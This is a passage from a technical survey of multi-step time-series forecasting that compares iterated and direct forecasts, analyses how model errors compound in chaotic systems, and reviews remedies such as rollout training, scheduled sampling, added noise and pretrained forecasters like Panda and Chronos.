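The direct error is larger than the iterated error by a factor of e^(Mλh). For the logistic map with 10,000 recorded values and local linear fits, w is about 0.0001, so at ten steps the iterated error is around 0.00001 and the direct error around 0.01. The direct forecast fails after about 13 steps, when e^(λh) reaches 1/w. The iterated forecast lasts M + 1 times as long, or about 27 steps, if the starting value is accurate enough. With M = 0 the two methods scale in the same way, so iterating has no advantage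 when the forecast is copied from neighbours.

This argument assumes noise-free data, a smooth map, lags that determine the state, and enough data for neighbouring states to be close together. Noise can remove the advantage of iteration. If each measurement has an error η, any forecast fails once e^(λh) reaches 1/η. When η is larger than w, that happens before the data become too sparse for the direct forecast, so both methods fail at about the same horizon. With 10,000 states on an attractor of dimension 2.1, w is about 1% of the attractor's size, so noise slightly above 1% is enough to remove the advantage. In the previous section's example with measurement noise, iterating a one-lag model was clearly worse than fitting directly.

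High dimension has a similar effect. On an attractor of dimension 10, the same 10,000 states lie about 40% of the attractor's size apart, so local approximation has almost no nearby states to use. A later study by Casdagli, summarised by Lillekjendlie and colleagues, agrees with this. He fitted linear models to neighbourhoods of every size, from a single nearest neighbour to the whole dataset. Models of the whole dataset seemed to do best when the data were very noisy or high-dimensional, and local models did best otherwise.

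*Local optimal prediction exploiting strangeness* explains that the neighbourhood size with the lowest prediction error can also help distinguish chaos from noise. The error should be lowest with the largest neighbourhood for a linear process driven by noise, and with only a few neighbours for a noise-free deterministic system.

Abarbanel tested iterated local fits on 48,000 points from the Lorenz system, using three lags and 1,000 starting states. For both linear and quadratic fits, the error grew approximately exponentially, at a rate set by the largest Lyapunov exponent. The same happened with voltages from a chaotic electronic circuit. A single linear model of the whole attractor would have an error as large as the attractor. *Forecasting causal dynamics with universal reservoirs* (2024) gives formal bounds on the iterated error of reservoir models, which are recurrent networks with fixed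 random connections and a trained output. These bounds hold up to a finite horizon once they include the second-order terms of the error.

### Tests on the Mackey–Glass equation

Lapedes and Farber made an early comparison of iterated and direct neural-network forecasts. They used the Mackey–Glass equation, in which the rate of change of a quantity depends on its value some time earlier. Their two series had delays of 17 and 30 time units, with attractors of dimension about 2.1 and 3.5. For the first series, the network had four inputs spaced six time units apart and 20 hidden units.

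Lapedes and Farber trained separate networks to forecast at horizons from 6 to 100 time units. They also used the 6-unit network to reach the longer horizons by repeatedly feeding its predictions back in. The iterated network was far more accurate at long range on both series. They expected this might happen because the map for 6 units ahead is less irregular than the map for 36, so a network might learn it extremely well. They described the choice of 6 units as an informed guess and did not test other step lengths.

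Polynomials of degree six gave the opposite result. Separate polynomials for each horizon were usable at short range, but an iterated polynomial was very unstable. High-degree polynomials can take extreme values just outside the data, so one poor prediction leads to a worse one. The model adds this instability, which the next section explains, to the system's own growth of errors.

Other researchers later tested their own methods on the series with the shorter delay, and Lillekjendlie and colleagues collected the results for 14 iterated steps of six units each, with 500 training examples. Neural networks, local linear models and several methods based on smooth local bumps had errors of similar size. Copying the successor of the nearest recorded state did badly, as expected from the scaling argument for M = 0. The choice of model also depends on the amount of data. Abarbanel reports that in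 Casdagli's tests, radial basis functions (a family of such bumps) did better with few data points, while local polynomials seemed better with around 10,000.

These results favour iteration when the series is clean and low-dimensional, the model is flexible and stays stable when iterated, and the horizon is well beyond one step but within the predictability time. Most of them come from noise-free simulations, which suit iteration best.

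### Following the trajectory and reproducing the statistics

After 20 steps, the second series in the logistic example is useless as a forecast of the first, but it is still a trajectory of the same system. Over a long run, both series have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125, and they spend the same share of time in every part of the range. Researchers often call following the particular trajectory "predicting the weather" and reproducing the long-run statistics "predicting the climate".

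Researchers usually measure how long a forecast follows the trajectory by its valid prediction time, the time until the error first exceeds a chosen threshold. They often divide it by the Lyapunov time to compare fast systems with slow ones. The two logistic series stay within a threshold of 0.2 of each other for 18 steps, or about 12.5 Lyapunov times. This figure depends on the threshold and the accuracy of the starting values, so it means little without them.

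For the long-run statistics there are several measures, all of which ignore timing:

- Attractor divergence compares how often the real and forecast trajectories visit each region. A common version is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages, over states drawn from the real attractor, the logarithm of the real density divided by the forecast's density. It is zero for a perfect match and large when the forecast rarely visits places that the real system does.
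- The power spectrum gives the share of the variance at each frequency. The Hellinger distance between two spectra is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no frequency in common.
- The Lyapunov exponent and the dimension of the attractor, estimated from the forecast, can be compared with those of the real data.

A model can predict one step ahead accurately and still get the Lyapunov exponents wrong. Abarbanel cites earlier work with Brown and Kadtke in which models that predicted extremely accurately had only negative exponents, although the data were chaotic. This happens because one-step errors depend on the values of the learned function, while the exponents depend on its slopes. For example, a staircase with thousands of tiny steps can approximate the logistic map and give excellent one-step predictions. But its slope is zero almost everywhere, so it pulls nearby states together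 and its iterated forecast must eventually repeat.

As a remedy, Abarbanel, Brown and Kadtke fitted the next value to a combination of predictions made from several earlier states. Lillekjendlie and colleagues report that the resulting models had slightly larger prediction errors but reproduced the system's general behaviour better.

### Panda and pretrained forecasters

All the models discussed so far learned from the system they were forecasting. In zero-shot forecasting, a model pretrained on many other series forecasts a new one from a stretch of its recent values, called the context, with no further training. *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) tested how far this works for chaotic systems.

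Lai and colleagues started from 129 known chaotic systems, including the Lorenz equations. A search program altered the parameters of these systems at random, coupled pairs so that one drove the other, and kept the combinations that passed several tests for chaos. This produced about 20,000 new systems for training. For testing, they set aside 20 of the original systems and everything descended from them, about 9,300 systems.

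Panda is a transformer neural network with 21 million parameters. It takes in 512 time points of all the observed variables and predicts the next 128 at once. It was trained to minimise squared error over those 128 points. For longer horizons it forecasts block by block, adding the predicted points to its input before predicting the next block.

The main comparison was with Chronos, a pretrained forecaster that sorts values into discrete bins, assigns a probability to each bin and forecasts one point at a time. Lai and colleagues tested it both as released and after further training on their chaotic systems. They also included DynaMix, a recurrent model by Hemmer and Durstewitz designed to preserve long-run statistics. The table gives the median percentage error (sMAPE, which divides each error by the size of the forecast and the outcome) and the mean KL divergence. Lower is better in every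 column.

| Model | Error, 128 steps | Error, 512 steps | KL, 512 steps | KL, 3,072 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 27.6 | 46.3 | 3.93 | 6.14 |
| Chronos, 20 million parameters, retrained | 30.3 | 48.8 | 4.72 | 5.93 |
| Chronos, 200 million parameters | 36.0 | 53.5 | 5.12 | 6.36 |
| DynaMix | 47.1 | 60.8 | 4.75 | 5.40 |

Panda followed the trajectories best. It also had the lowest KL divergence up to 1,024 steps, but its divergence grew faster than the others'. The retrained Chronos matched Panda by 2,048 steps and had a lower divergence at 3,072, where DynaMix had the lowest of all despite having the largest short-range errors. The differences between the average KL figures are modest compared with the variation across systems, which has standard deviations of 3.5 or more. Lai and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair to DynaMix, which benefits from longer contexts than the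 512 points it had here.

They attribute the pattern to how the models were trained. Most of the transformers trained to reduce short-range errors, including Panda, eventually regress to the mean. Training on squared error encourages this, as the previous section explained, and block-wise forecasting probably makes it worse, since each flattened block becomes context for the next. A forecast that flattens fails as a simulation of the system, because no real trajectory on the attractor fades to a flat line.

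The power spectrum barely shows the problem. Panda's Hellinger distance stayed at about 0.25 from 512 to 3,584 steps, the lowest of the models at every length, while its KL divergence rose from 3.93 to 6.39. Comparing normalised spectra can miss a loss of amplitude, which is a good reason to report more than one measure.

Lai and colleagues found that pretraining Panda to fill in missing stretches of a series made its forecasts more accurate within a block but made its rollouts worse. Adding polynomial combinations of the inputs improved the rollouts. With the total amount of training data fixed, errors on new systems fell as the number of different training systems rose from about 156 to 20,000. Panda also beat the retrained Chronos on recordings of a double pendulum, crawling worms and electronic circuits, all of which differed from its simulated training data in noise and missing values.

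### Context parroting

Chronos avoids the flat line because at long horizons it copies sequences from its context, which Lai and colleagues call parroting. Its training rewards assigning high probability to the correct bin, which doesn't particularly favour outputting an average of several possible values. Copying keeps the long-run statistics roughly right because a chaotic system repeatedly returns near certain repeating paths, called unstable periodic orbits, so a sequence from the recent past is a plausible sequence for the future. Lai and colleagues note that Zhang and Gilpin had earlier found Chronos competitive at forecasting chaos, but that parroting leads to over-confident predictions on unfamiliar kinds of data.

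Parroting closely resembles the old method of copying what followed the nearest recorded state, so the scaling argument with M = 0 roughly estimates how long it can follow a trajectory. The best match in a context of N points is off by about N^(−1/d), and that error then grows at the system's usual rate. Following the trajectory for one more Lyapunov time requires a context eᵈ times as long, which is about eight times as long on an attractor of dimension 2.1. Long-run statistics are much easier to reproduce, because a context that covers most of the attractor already contains them.

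High scores for the statistics therefore don't show that a model has learned the rule behind the series. A forecaster can compare the model with a baseline that finds the earlier part of the context most similar to the latest values and copies what came next. If a large model does no better than this baseline, it may be doing little more than copying.

Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should train models to reconstruct dynamical systems from data, because almost all time series come from such systems and access to their equations would arguably give theoretically optimal forecasts. A good reconstruction would have the right long-run statistics and avoid Panda's slide to the mean, but it would not remove the error in the starting state. Even with the exact equation of the logistic map and a starting value accurate to one part in a million, a single run loses the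 trajectory after about 20 steps.

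## How a model's own errors build up, and how training can limit them

A learned model makes a new error at every step, on top of any error in its starting value, and it may amplify old errors faster than the real system would. These faults can ruin forecasts even of series that are not chaotic, but better training can sometimes reduce them.

### The error recursion

Let f be the true one-step function and f̂ the model. Start both from the same observed value and iterate both without noise. After h steps the true function has reached xₕ and the model has reached xₕ + eₕ, where eₕ is the model's accumulated error. Adding and subtracting f̂(xₕ) splits the next error into two parts:

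eₕ₊₁ = [f̂(xₕ + eₕ) − f̂(xₕ)] + [f̂(xₕ) − f(xₕ)]

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, derive this identity for neural emulators, which are networks that replace one step of a numerical solver. The second bracket is the fresh error that the model makes from a correct input. Call it dₕ. The first bracket is what the model turns the old error into. For small errors it is roughly aₕeₕ, where aₕ is the slope of f̂ at xₕ, so

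eₕ₊₁ ≈ aₕeₕ + dₕ

When the state has several variables or lags, aₕ is a matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian.

One-step training makes dₕ small but does not directly control aₕ. According to *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026), this is why models with similar one-step accuracy diverge at different rates. In its experiments, networks that output the next state directly amplified small disturbances orders of magnitude faster than networks built around a numerical integration scheme. Several of the integration-based networks still drifted in the longest rollouts because their one-step errors added up.

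### A bound on the accumulated error

Suppose that the model's slope never exceeds L in size and its one-step error never exceeds ε. Then the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + … + Lʰ⁻¹) after h. Summing this geometric series gives

|eₕ| ≤ ε(Lʰ − 1)/(L − 1)

when L is not 1, and |eₕ| ≤ εh when it is. If L is below 1, the bound levels off at ε/(1 − L), because the model shrinks old errors as fast as it adds new ones. At L = 1 the bound grows in a straight line, and above 1 it grows exponentially. With ε = 0.01 it takes these values:

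| L | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 1,378 |

The real error is often far smaller than the bound, because the bound applies the steepest slope at every step. In the logistic map at r = 4, the slope reaches a magnitude of 4 at the ends of the range, but errors only double per step on average. After ten steps the bound is about 350,000ε, while the typical error is around 1,000ε. The bound also assumes that all one-step errors push in the same direction, but in practice many cancel.

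With several lags, the bound can grow without limit even for a stable model. In the three-lag example from the first section, if the newest input rises by 1, the next forecast rises by 0.5, and the input moves down one place in the window unchanged. The window has then changed by √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12, so L is at least 1.12. Yet the model's largest root is 0.865, so any error in its window eventually dies out. For a linear model, the roots are a much better guide than the bound to whether errors will grow.

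### How a small slope error makes a forecast explode

Suppose a one-lag series has a true slope of 0.98, but the forecaster estimates it as 1.02. If the latest value is 1 unit above the mean, the correct forecast at 100 steps is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13 units above the mean. The fitted model gives 1.02¹⁰⁰, or 7.2 units. The series is not chaotic, so this growth comes entirely from the model's error in the slope.

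The fault barely shows in one-step errors. The variance of this series is about 25 times that of its noise, so the wrong slope raises the one-step MSE by only 0.04² × 25, or 4%. At 100 steps, however, the MSE is about 52 times that of always forecasting the mean. An equally large mistake in the other direction does little harm, because a slope of 0.94 gives a 100-step forecast of 0.002 units instead of 0.13. A forecaster with good reason to think a series is stationary can therefore prevent the explosion by restricting the model's roots to sizes below 1.

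Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, uses the same one-lag formula to argue against forecasting from very frequent data. A one-year forecast takes 12 steps with monthly data but 365 with daily data, so the error from a biased slope has more steps over which to compound. The argument applies fully only if the fitted slope exceeds 1. If the true slope is 0.98 and the estimate is 0.99, the gap between the forecasts from the two slopes peaks at about 0.25 after 69 steps and shrinks to 0.025 by step 365.

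Moreira's own results are mixed. He forecast a year of Portuguese public contracts for IT services with ten models and measured the error in the annual total. Holt–Winters smoothing, which extrapolates a trend and a seasonal pattern, was off by 426% with daily data. Linear regression was off by 16% to 17% at every frequency. An LSTM (a recurrent neural network with a memory) was off by 20% with monthly data, 36% with fortnightly data and only 4% with daily data. The LSTM figures come from a single random seed, and errors in opposite directions cancel in an annual total, so the daily result may be partly luck. Even so, the error clearly depends on more than the number of steps.

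### Separating the model's growth from the system's

In a chaotic system, errors grow even if the model's slopes are exactly right. Bangera and Gupta measure how much growth the model adds. They record the model's one-step errors along a true trajectory and calculate how large the total error would be if those errors grew according to the true system's slopes. They divide the actual error by this figure to get the amplification ratio, ρ. A ratio of 1 means the errors grow as much as they would in the real system, and a ratio of 4 means the model's slopes have made the total error four times as large as it would be with the true slopes.

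One of their emulators had a one-step error of 0.4%, but its error passed 50% within four steps. It emulated the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic waves, whose Lyapunov time in this set-up was 57 steps. Over four steps the equation itself would amplify an error by only about 7% on average, so nearly all of the growth must have come from the emulator.

Bangera and Gupta then tried to correct the slopes by continuing to train each model with an added penalty for differences between its slopes and the solver's. They tested 21 combinations of equation, network type and network size, and compared errors after one Lyapunov time. The correction reduced the error by more than 10% in only one of the 34 training runs with a ratio of at most 1.25, but in all 20 runs with a ratio of 4 or more. In those 20 runs, the error fell by an average factor of 8 for the small networks and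 55 for the larger ones.

A short formula explains the difference. If the correction multiplies every one-step error by α and changes the ratio from ρ to ρ′, it multiplies the long-range error by αρ′/ρ. At best ρ′ is 1, so for a model with ρ = 1.25, the correction can cut long-range error by at most 20% if one-step error stays the same, and a 25% rise in one-step error cancels that reduction. With ρ = 10, the correction can still cut long-range error to an eighth of its original size despite the same rise.

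For measured series, the true slopes are unknown, so nobody can calculate the ratio exactly. A rough substitute is to start two rollouts from almost identical inputs and compare how fast they separate with how fast stretches of the recorded series that start out similar separate. If the rollouts separate much faster, the model is probably adding instability of its own.

### Predicted changes added into levels

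When a forecaster predicts the changes in a trending series and adds them to the latest level, the level forecast h steps ahead is

ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ + Δŷₜ₊₁ + Δŷₜ₊₂ + … + Δŷₜ₊ₕ

where each Δŷ is a predicted change. The sum carries every past error forward in full, which corresponds to L = 1 in the bound.

If the errors in the predicted changes are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s, their sum over h steps has variance hs². The typical error in the level is therefore s√h, which doubles when the horizon quadruples. If each predicted change is also too high by a constant b, this adds bh to the level error, and the MSE becomes hs² + h²b². The bias contributes more than half of the MSE after (s/b)² steps. A bias one-tenth the size of s is almost undetectable one step ahead but accounts for half of the MSE at step 100. Better training can reduce the bias, but if the changes are unpredictable,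 as in a random walk, it can't remove the √h growth.

In *Leaky-Integrator Reconstruction*, Yang (2026) tested models of this kind on twenty series, including share indices, cryptocurrencies, exchange rates, electricity, weather and road traffic. Yang trained nine types of model to predict the next change from the previous 96, then ran them on their own predictions for 336 steps. Yang measured the average absolute error over those steps, in standard deviations of the training data.

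Yang's remedy is a leaky sum. It keeps a running total sₕ of the predicted changes, multiplies the old total by a constant γ below 1 before adding each new change, and adds the result to the latest observed level:

sₕ = γsₕ₋₁ + Δŷₜ₊ₕ, with ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ + sₕ

The influence of each predicted change then fades as later ones arrive. If the model's errors are independent, their accumulated standard deviation levels off at s/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3s for γ = 0.9. An ordinary sum would reach 18s by step 336. The fix needs no retraining, and Yang used γ = 0.9 for every neural network and every series:

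| Model | Error with ordinary sum | Error with leaky sum |
|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| DLinear (a nearly linear network) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Six other neural networks | 1.56 to 1.77 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Small transformer | 3.80 | 0.97 |

For the seven networks in the last two rows, the reduction averaged about 3% over 24 steps, 23% over 96 and 51% over 336. The linear autoregression was already stable, so the leak made it 9.3% worse. Yang recommends using the leak only if errors on validation data grow faster than √h.

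Much of the gain probably comes from discarding the networks' predictions. With γ = 0.9, a constant predicted change of μ per step never adds more than 10μ to the level, even after 336 steps, so the long-range forecast stays close to the latest observation. Yang also found that lowering γ below 0.9 hardly changed the networks' error at 336 steps. At γ = 0 the forecast is the latest observation plus one predicted change, so the other predicted changes seem to have added more error than information. The leak will fail on a series with a real and lasting trend. It raised the average error on the S&P 500 share index from 0.90 to 0.96, the only one of the twenty series on which it did not help.

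None of the repaired networks matched the linear autoregression with an ordinary sum. The largest gains came on four series with no clear trend, where the seven networks' average error fell from 3.53 to 1.10. But a forecaster has little reason to sum changes on such series. If the values were normally distributed and the test period resembled the training period, always forecasting the mean would give an error of about 0.80.

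Yang also tested whether feedback caused the divergence. In a control experiment, Yang gave three of the networks the true past at every step and summed their predicted changes as usual. The average error was 2.3, compared with 1.8 when the same networks ran on their own predictions, so feedback was not the cause. The predictions were biased, and the bias accumulated in the sum whatever the inputs were. Feedback even reduced the error slightly, because the networks' inputs shrank as they ran. Training these networks on their own predictions would help only if it also removed the bias.

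### Inputs unlike the training data

Training a model to predict one step ahead from observed inputs is called teacher forcing. In a rollout, the model's own predictions may form inputs that never occur in the data. Many researchers use the term "exposure bias" for this mismatch between training and use.

Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, prove that one-step training may not determine the multi-step forecast. If a rollout reaches an input outside the range of the observed ones, two models can give identical predictions for every observed input but different two-step forecasts, and the training data can't be used to choose between them. The forecast then depends on how the model extrapolates, which is why the high-degree polynomials of Lapedes and Farber exploded.

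An input that appears in the training data can mislead the model just as much. In an example from Green and colleagues, each value repeats the one three steps earlier, but the model receives only the latest two values. Suppose both are 1, and the hidden value before them is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The next value will be 1 or −1, so the best forecast is 0. The model's next input is therefore 1 followed by 0. In the data, −1 always follows that pair, so the model predicts −1. The correct value is 1, because the value three steps earlier was 1. The model makes this error because it treats the 0, an average of two possible values, as an observation.

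To see how far rollouts depart from the data, Green and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell observed inputs from rollout inputs. Its accuracy generally rose with the number of steps. The difference was largest for ETTh1, a series of sensor readings from an electricity transformer, moderate for a noisy Mackey–Glass series, and small for weather measurements.

### Training on whole rollouts

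The most direct remedy is to include the rollout in the training objective. Starting from an observed state, the model makes K predictions in a row, each from the previous one, and training minimises the average squared error over all K:

loss = (1/K) × Σ (yₜ₊ₖ − ŷₜ₊ₖ)², summed over k = 1 to K

Training then adjusts the parameters according to their effect on every step, including how early predictions affect later ones. Klein's 1968 criterion was an early version of this for linear models.

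In the measurement-noise example from the section on flat forecasts, one-step training gave a slope of 0.76. Minimising the ten-step error instead gives a slope of 0.929, because 0.929¹⁰ equals 0.479, the best slope for a direct ten-step forecast. This lowers the ten-step MSE from 0.94 to 0.77 of the recorded variance but raises the one-step MSE from 0.42 to 0.45. The trade-off arises because no single slope is best at both horizons. A correctly specified model avoids it, as in the simulation by Wang and colleagues.

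Ben Taieb and Atiya tested a version that fits a separate set of parameters for each horizon by minimising the iterated error at that horizon. They used nearest-neighbour models on three simulated processes, with series of 50, 100 and 400 observations. The results were close to those of ordinary iteration at short horizons and better at long ones, mainly because the estimation variance was lower. They also note that the method still requires a single function that gives the right answer when applied h times, which can leave some bias that a direct model would avoid.

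Rollout training becomes difficult as K grows. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters using gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. A parameter's effect on the forecast follows the same recursion as the error: each step multiplies the existing effect by the model's slope and adds a new effect. In a chaotic system, gradients therefore grow exponentially. For a model of the logistic map, a 20-step rollout multiplies the effect of an early change by about 2²⁰, or a million. The loss rises and falls so sharply as the parameters vary that the gradient is a poor guide to improvement. Capping the gradient's size prevents numerical overflow but does not make its direction more useful.

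Training on long rollouts also pushes a model towards smooth output. Beyond the predictability time, a model can reduce its squared error by pulling its predictions towards the mean, even though the real system keeps fluctuating. For both reasons, K is usually fairly small. *Comparative Study of Neural Surrogate Architectures for Autoregressive Prediction* (2026), which covers networks that simulate the inside of a battery, uses K = 10 to balance long-range stability against the amount of computation. Developers of weather models also train on rollouts and face the same smoothing.

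Rollout training is especially demanding for diffusion models, which generate each new state through a long series of small denoising steps. According to *Bias-Constrained Diffusion Schedules for PDE Emulations* (2026), straightforward rollout training requires a prohibitive amount of computation because every simulated time step requires the full series. A variant called the pushforward trick requires less computation. It runs the model forward, treats the result as a fixed input, and computes gradients only for the final step. Even this is impractical for diffusion models, since producing that input already requires a full denoising series.

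### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, feeds the model the true value with some probability at each step during training, and the model's own prediction otherwise. The probability starts near 1 and falls as training goes on, so the model trains first on easy inputs and then increasingly on inputs that contain its own errors. In *SMORE* (2026), a method for simulating physical systems in compressed form, the probability sets how often the simulation restarts from a true state, and it shrinks by a constant factor with each pass through the data.

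Green and colleagues compared scheduled sampling with teacher forcing on their three series, using a small network with 20 inputs and rollouts of 20 steps. The probability of using a true input fell steadily from 1 to 0.2. They also tried tagging each input as observed or predicted. The table gives the rollout MSE divided by that of teacher forcing, averaged over five training runs, so values below 1 are improvements.

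| Series and method | Early steps | Middle steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, scheduled sampling | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| ETTh1, with tags | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Mackey–Glass, scheduled sampling | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Mackey–Glass, with tags | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Weather, scheduled sampling | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Weather, with tags | 1.58 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Ordinary scheduled sampling clearly helped only on the Mackey–Glass series, and it consistently hurt on ETTh1. Rollout inputs differed most from observed ones on ETTh1, so a large mismatch does not guarantee that training on rollout inputs will help. With the tags, scheduled sampling appeared to help on ETTh1, but the runs varied by about 0.1, so the gain is uncertain. On the weather series, the tagged networks were erratic.

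The repeating series shows how scheduled sampling can go wrong. For the input of 0 and 1, the correct answer is −1 if both values are observed and 1 if the 0 is a prediction. Without tags to mark which values are predictions, a network trained on a mixture of the two cases learns an answer between −1 and 1. With equal numbers of each, it learns to predict 0, which is wrong in both cases and makes the rollout flatter.

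### Data as Demonstrator and added noise

Data as Demonstrator, a method borrowed from imitation learning, turns the model's mistakes into new training examples. The forecaster fits a one-step model and runs it along the training series. Each state the model predicts becomes a new input, with the true next value of the series as its target. The forecaster adds these pairs to the original data, refits the model, and repeats, keeping the version that does best on validation data. Each fit is an ordinary one-step regression, so no gradients pass through the rollout, where they could explode. The method also works with models that have no gradients, such as decision trees.

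Somalwar and colleagues note that the method has improved forecasts in practice. But the new examples teach the model to jump back to the recorded path, which the real system would not do from the same state. The difference is small while the rollout is close to the path. Once chaos has separated them, the target is nearly unrelated to the input, and the model learns to predict an average. The right correction may also depend on how long the rollout has been running. *New Results on Multi-Step Traffic Flow Prediction* (2018) therefore adds the step number to the inputs, so the model can learn a different correction for each step.

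Green and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a single round of this method. They collected the states that a teacher-forced network reached in its rollouts and trained new networks to predict the true next value from them. The new networks often matched or beat the original on the Mackey–Glass and weather series but were much worse on ETTh1, even though they were tested on the same kind of input they had trained on.

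An even simpler method is to add random noise to each training input and leave the target unchanged. The model then learns to give nearly the same answer for slightly wrong inputs, which lowers its slopes and the rate at which it amplifies errors. Bangera and Gupta set the size of the noise equal to the model's typical one-step error. This worked about as well as their best slope-matching method and is far more practical for measured series, because it does not need exact slopes from a solver. In the small networks whose amplification ratio was already close to 1, each method improved at most one of 17 runs.

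Too much noise flattens the forecast, for the same reason that measurement noise does. In a one-lag linear model, adding noise with variance q times that of the series divides the fitted slope by 1 + q. Noise with a standard deviation one-tenth that of the series lowers the slope by 1%, but over 100 steps this reduction compounds and shrinks the forecast's deviation from the mean to 37% of its correct size.

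People who use large pretrained models often cannot retrain them. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a correction for forecasters based on frozen language models. A small added component estimates the current error and feeds a correction back into the rollout, and a penalty limits how sensitive the system is to its inputs, to try to keep L small. The true values are not available during the forecast, so the correction can work only if the component can predict the error from its inputs.

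### Recurrent memory at several time scales

Dhingra and San (2026), in *Stabilizing Autoregressive Forecasts in Chaotic Systems via Multi-Rate Latent Recurrence*, combine several of these training methods with a new architecture, MSR-HINE. Its main network predicts the state one step at a time. Two recurrent modules keep compressed summaries of the state, one of its broadest features and one of finer detail, and the coarser module updates less often. Before each step, the modules predict the new summaries, which the main network uses as extra inputs. After the step, MSR-HINE computes summaries from the predicted state, blends them with the earlier ones and adjusts the modules' memories to match.

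Training begins with teacher forcing on windows of 32 steps for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and 16 for Lorenz-96, a simple stand-in for the atmosphere made of 40 variables linked in a ring. Scheduled sampling is then phased in. Later, the model runs entirely on its own predictions for the last part of each window (up to 60% for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky), and errors at later steps get more weight.

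Dhingra and San compared MSR-HINE with a plain convolutional network of the same basic type and with HINE, an earlier design that also uses coarse summaries but has no recurrent memory. The table gives the root-mean-square error:

| System and step | Plain network | HINE | MSR-HINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 10 | 0.0216 | 0.0121 | 0.0037 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 100 | 0.462 | 0.205 | 0.064 |
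| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 400 | 2.94 | 1.92 | 1.09 |
| Lorenz-96, 50 | 2.86 | 2.94 | 0.26 |
| Lorenz-96, 100 | 4.72 | 4.98 | 3.44 |

On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the correlation between MSR-HINE's forecast pattern and the true one stayed above 0.5 for all 400 steps of the test, compared with 241 steps for the plain network. On Lorenz-96, it stayed above 0.5 for all 100 steps, compared with 58. The published MSR-HINE errors for Lorenz-96 at steps 10 and 25 are identical to those for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, including the standard deviations. This is probably a copying mistake, so only the later error figures for Lorenz-96 are usable.

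MSR-HINE's advantage seems to come more from smaller early errors than from slower error growth. Between steps 10 and 100 of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test, the error grew 17-fold for both MSR-HINE and HINE and 21-fold for the plain network. MSR-HINE was already almost six times as accurate as the plain network at step 10.

It is also unclear how much the recurrent memory contributes. In both systems, the current state fully determines the next one, so a perfect one-step model would need no memory. Dhingra and San trained the plain network only with teacher forcing, but they also trained MSR-HINE on its own predictions and added penalties for errors in its large-scale patterns. They report no results with individual components removed, so the large improvement could come from the architecture, the training or both.

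## A separate model for each horizon

All the methods in the previous section still feed the model its own predictions. Direct forecasting avoids this by training a separate model for each horizon, with only observed values as inputs. This requires learning H relationships from the data instead of one, and the distant ones are usually harder to learn.

### The procedure and its costs

Given a series of T observations, the procedure is:

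1. Take a horizon h and choose a number of lags p for it.
2. Pair every run of p consecutive observations with the value h steps after the end of the run.
3. Fit a function fₕ to these pairs by minimising the squared error.
4. Apply fₕ to the latest p observations and record the result as the forecast for h steps ahead.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every other horizon up to H.

The number of lags can differ between horizons. In *Direct Autoregressive Predictors for Multistep Prediction*, Bhansali (1997) fits a new autoregression for each horizon and selects its lags from the data.

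Direct forecasting is also convenient when the model uses other variables. Suppose a central bank predicts unemployment from past unemployment and interest rates. To iterate that model for twelve months, the bank must also forecast interest rates (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2009, *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*). A direct twelve-month model needs only the unemployment and interest rates already observed.

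The most obvious drawback is the extra computation. An hourly forecast for two days requires training 48 models, which is easy with linear regressions but not with large neural networks.

Longer horizons also leave fewer training pairs, because the last h observations have no outcome to pair with. A series of T observations with p lags gives T − p − h + 1 pairs. Five years of monthly data with three lags give 57 pairs at a horizon of one month but only 34 at 24 months. With thousands of observations, this loss hardly matters.

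A less obvious drawback is that the training errors overlap. In a correct one-lag model, the twelve-month forecast error is a weighted sum of twelve monthly noise terms, and the next month's error contains eleven of the same terms. One unusual month therefore affects twelve training errors in a row, and the training pairs carry less information than the same number of independent pairs would. Overlap also distorts the choice of lags. Ben Taieb and Atiya cite a proof by Bruce Hansen that the usual selection criteria penalise extra parameters too lightly in multi-step models. Hansen recommends leaving out h observations at a time, instead of one, in cross-validation. Pesaran and colleagues adapt two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, to allow for the overlap.

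Finally, nothing ensures that the separate forecasts form a plausible path. Ben Taieb and Atiya warn of unrealistic jumps between neighbouring horizons. For example, direct forecasts of total rainfall since the start of the month might give a lower total for the 20th than for the 19th, although the total cannot fall.

### When the one-step model lacks a lag

Suppose that each value depends only on the value two steps earlier:

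yₜ = 0.6yₜ₋₂ + εₜ

The even-numbered and odd-numbered values then form two unrelated series, so neighbouring values have zero correlation. A one-lag model fitted by minimising one-step errors has a slope of 0, and iterating it gives a two-step slope of 0² = 0. The forecast is the mean at every horizon, with an MSE equal to the variance of the series.

A direct one-lag model for two steps ahead regresses yₜ₊₂ on yₜ and finds the slope of 0.6. Its MSE is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of the series variance, which is the irreducible error at that horizon. With unlimited data, the MSEs as shares of the series variance are:

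| Horizon | Iterated, one lag | Direct, one lag | Iterated, two lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

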